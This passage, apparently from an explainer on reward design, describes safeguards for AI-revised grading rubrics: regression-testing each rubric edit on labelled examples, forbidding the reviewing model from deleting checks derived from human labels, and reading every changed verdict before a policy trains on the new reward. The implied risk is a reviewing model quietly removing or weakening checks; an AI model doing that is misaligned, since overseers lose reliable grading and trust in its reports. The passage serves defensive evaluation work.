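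Their remedy is to test rubric edits as programmers test code changes. Each revision must pass on labelled examples, and the reviewing model can't delete checks that came from human labels. The test also splits responsibility for each failed report equally among the checks it failed, to show which checks catch real flaws and which reject good work. With these rules, 9 of 10 rubrics that had been getting worse stayed within 5 points of their original quality. Before the policy trains on the new reward, the developer can test the sentence about length by running the old and new prompts on the same few hundred labelled pairs and reading every pair where the verdict changed.
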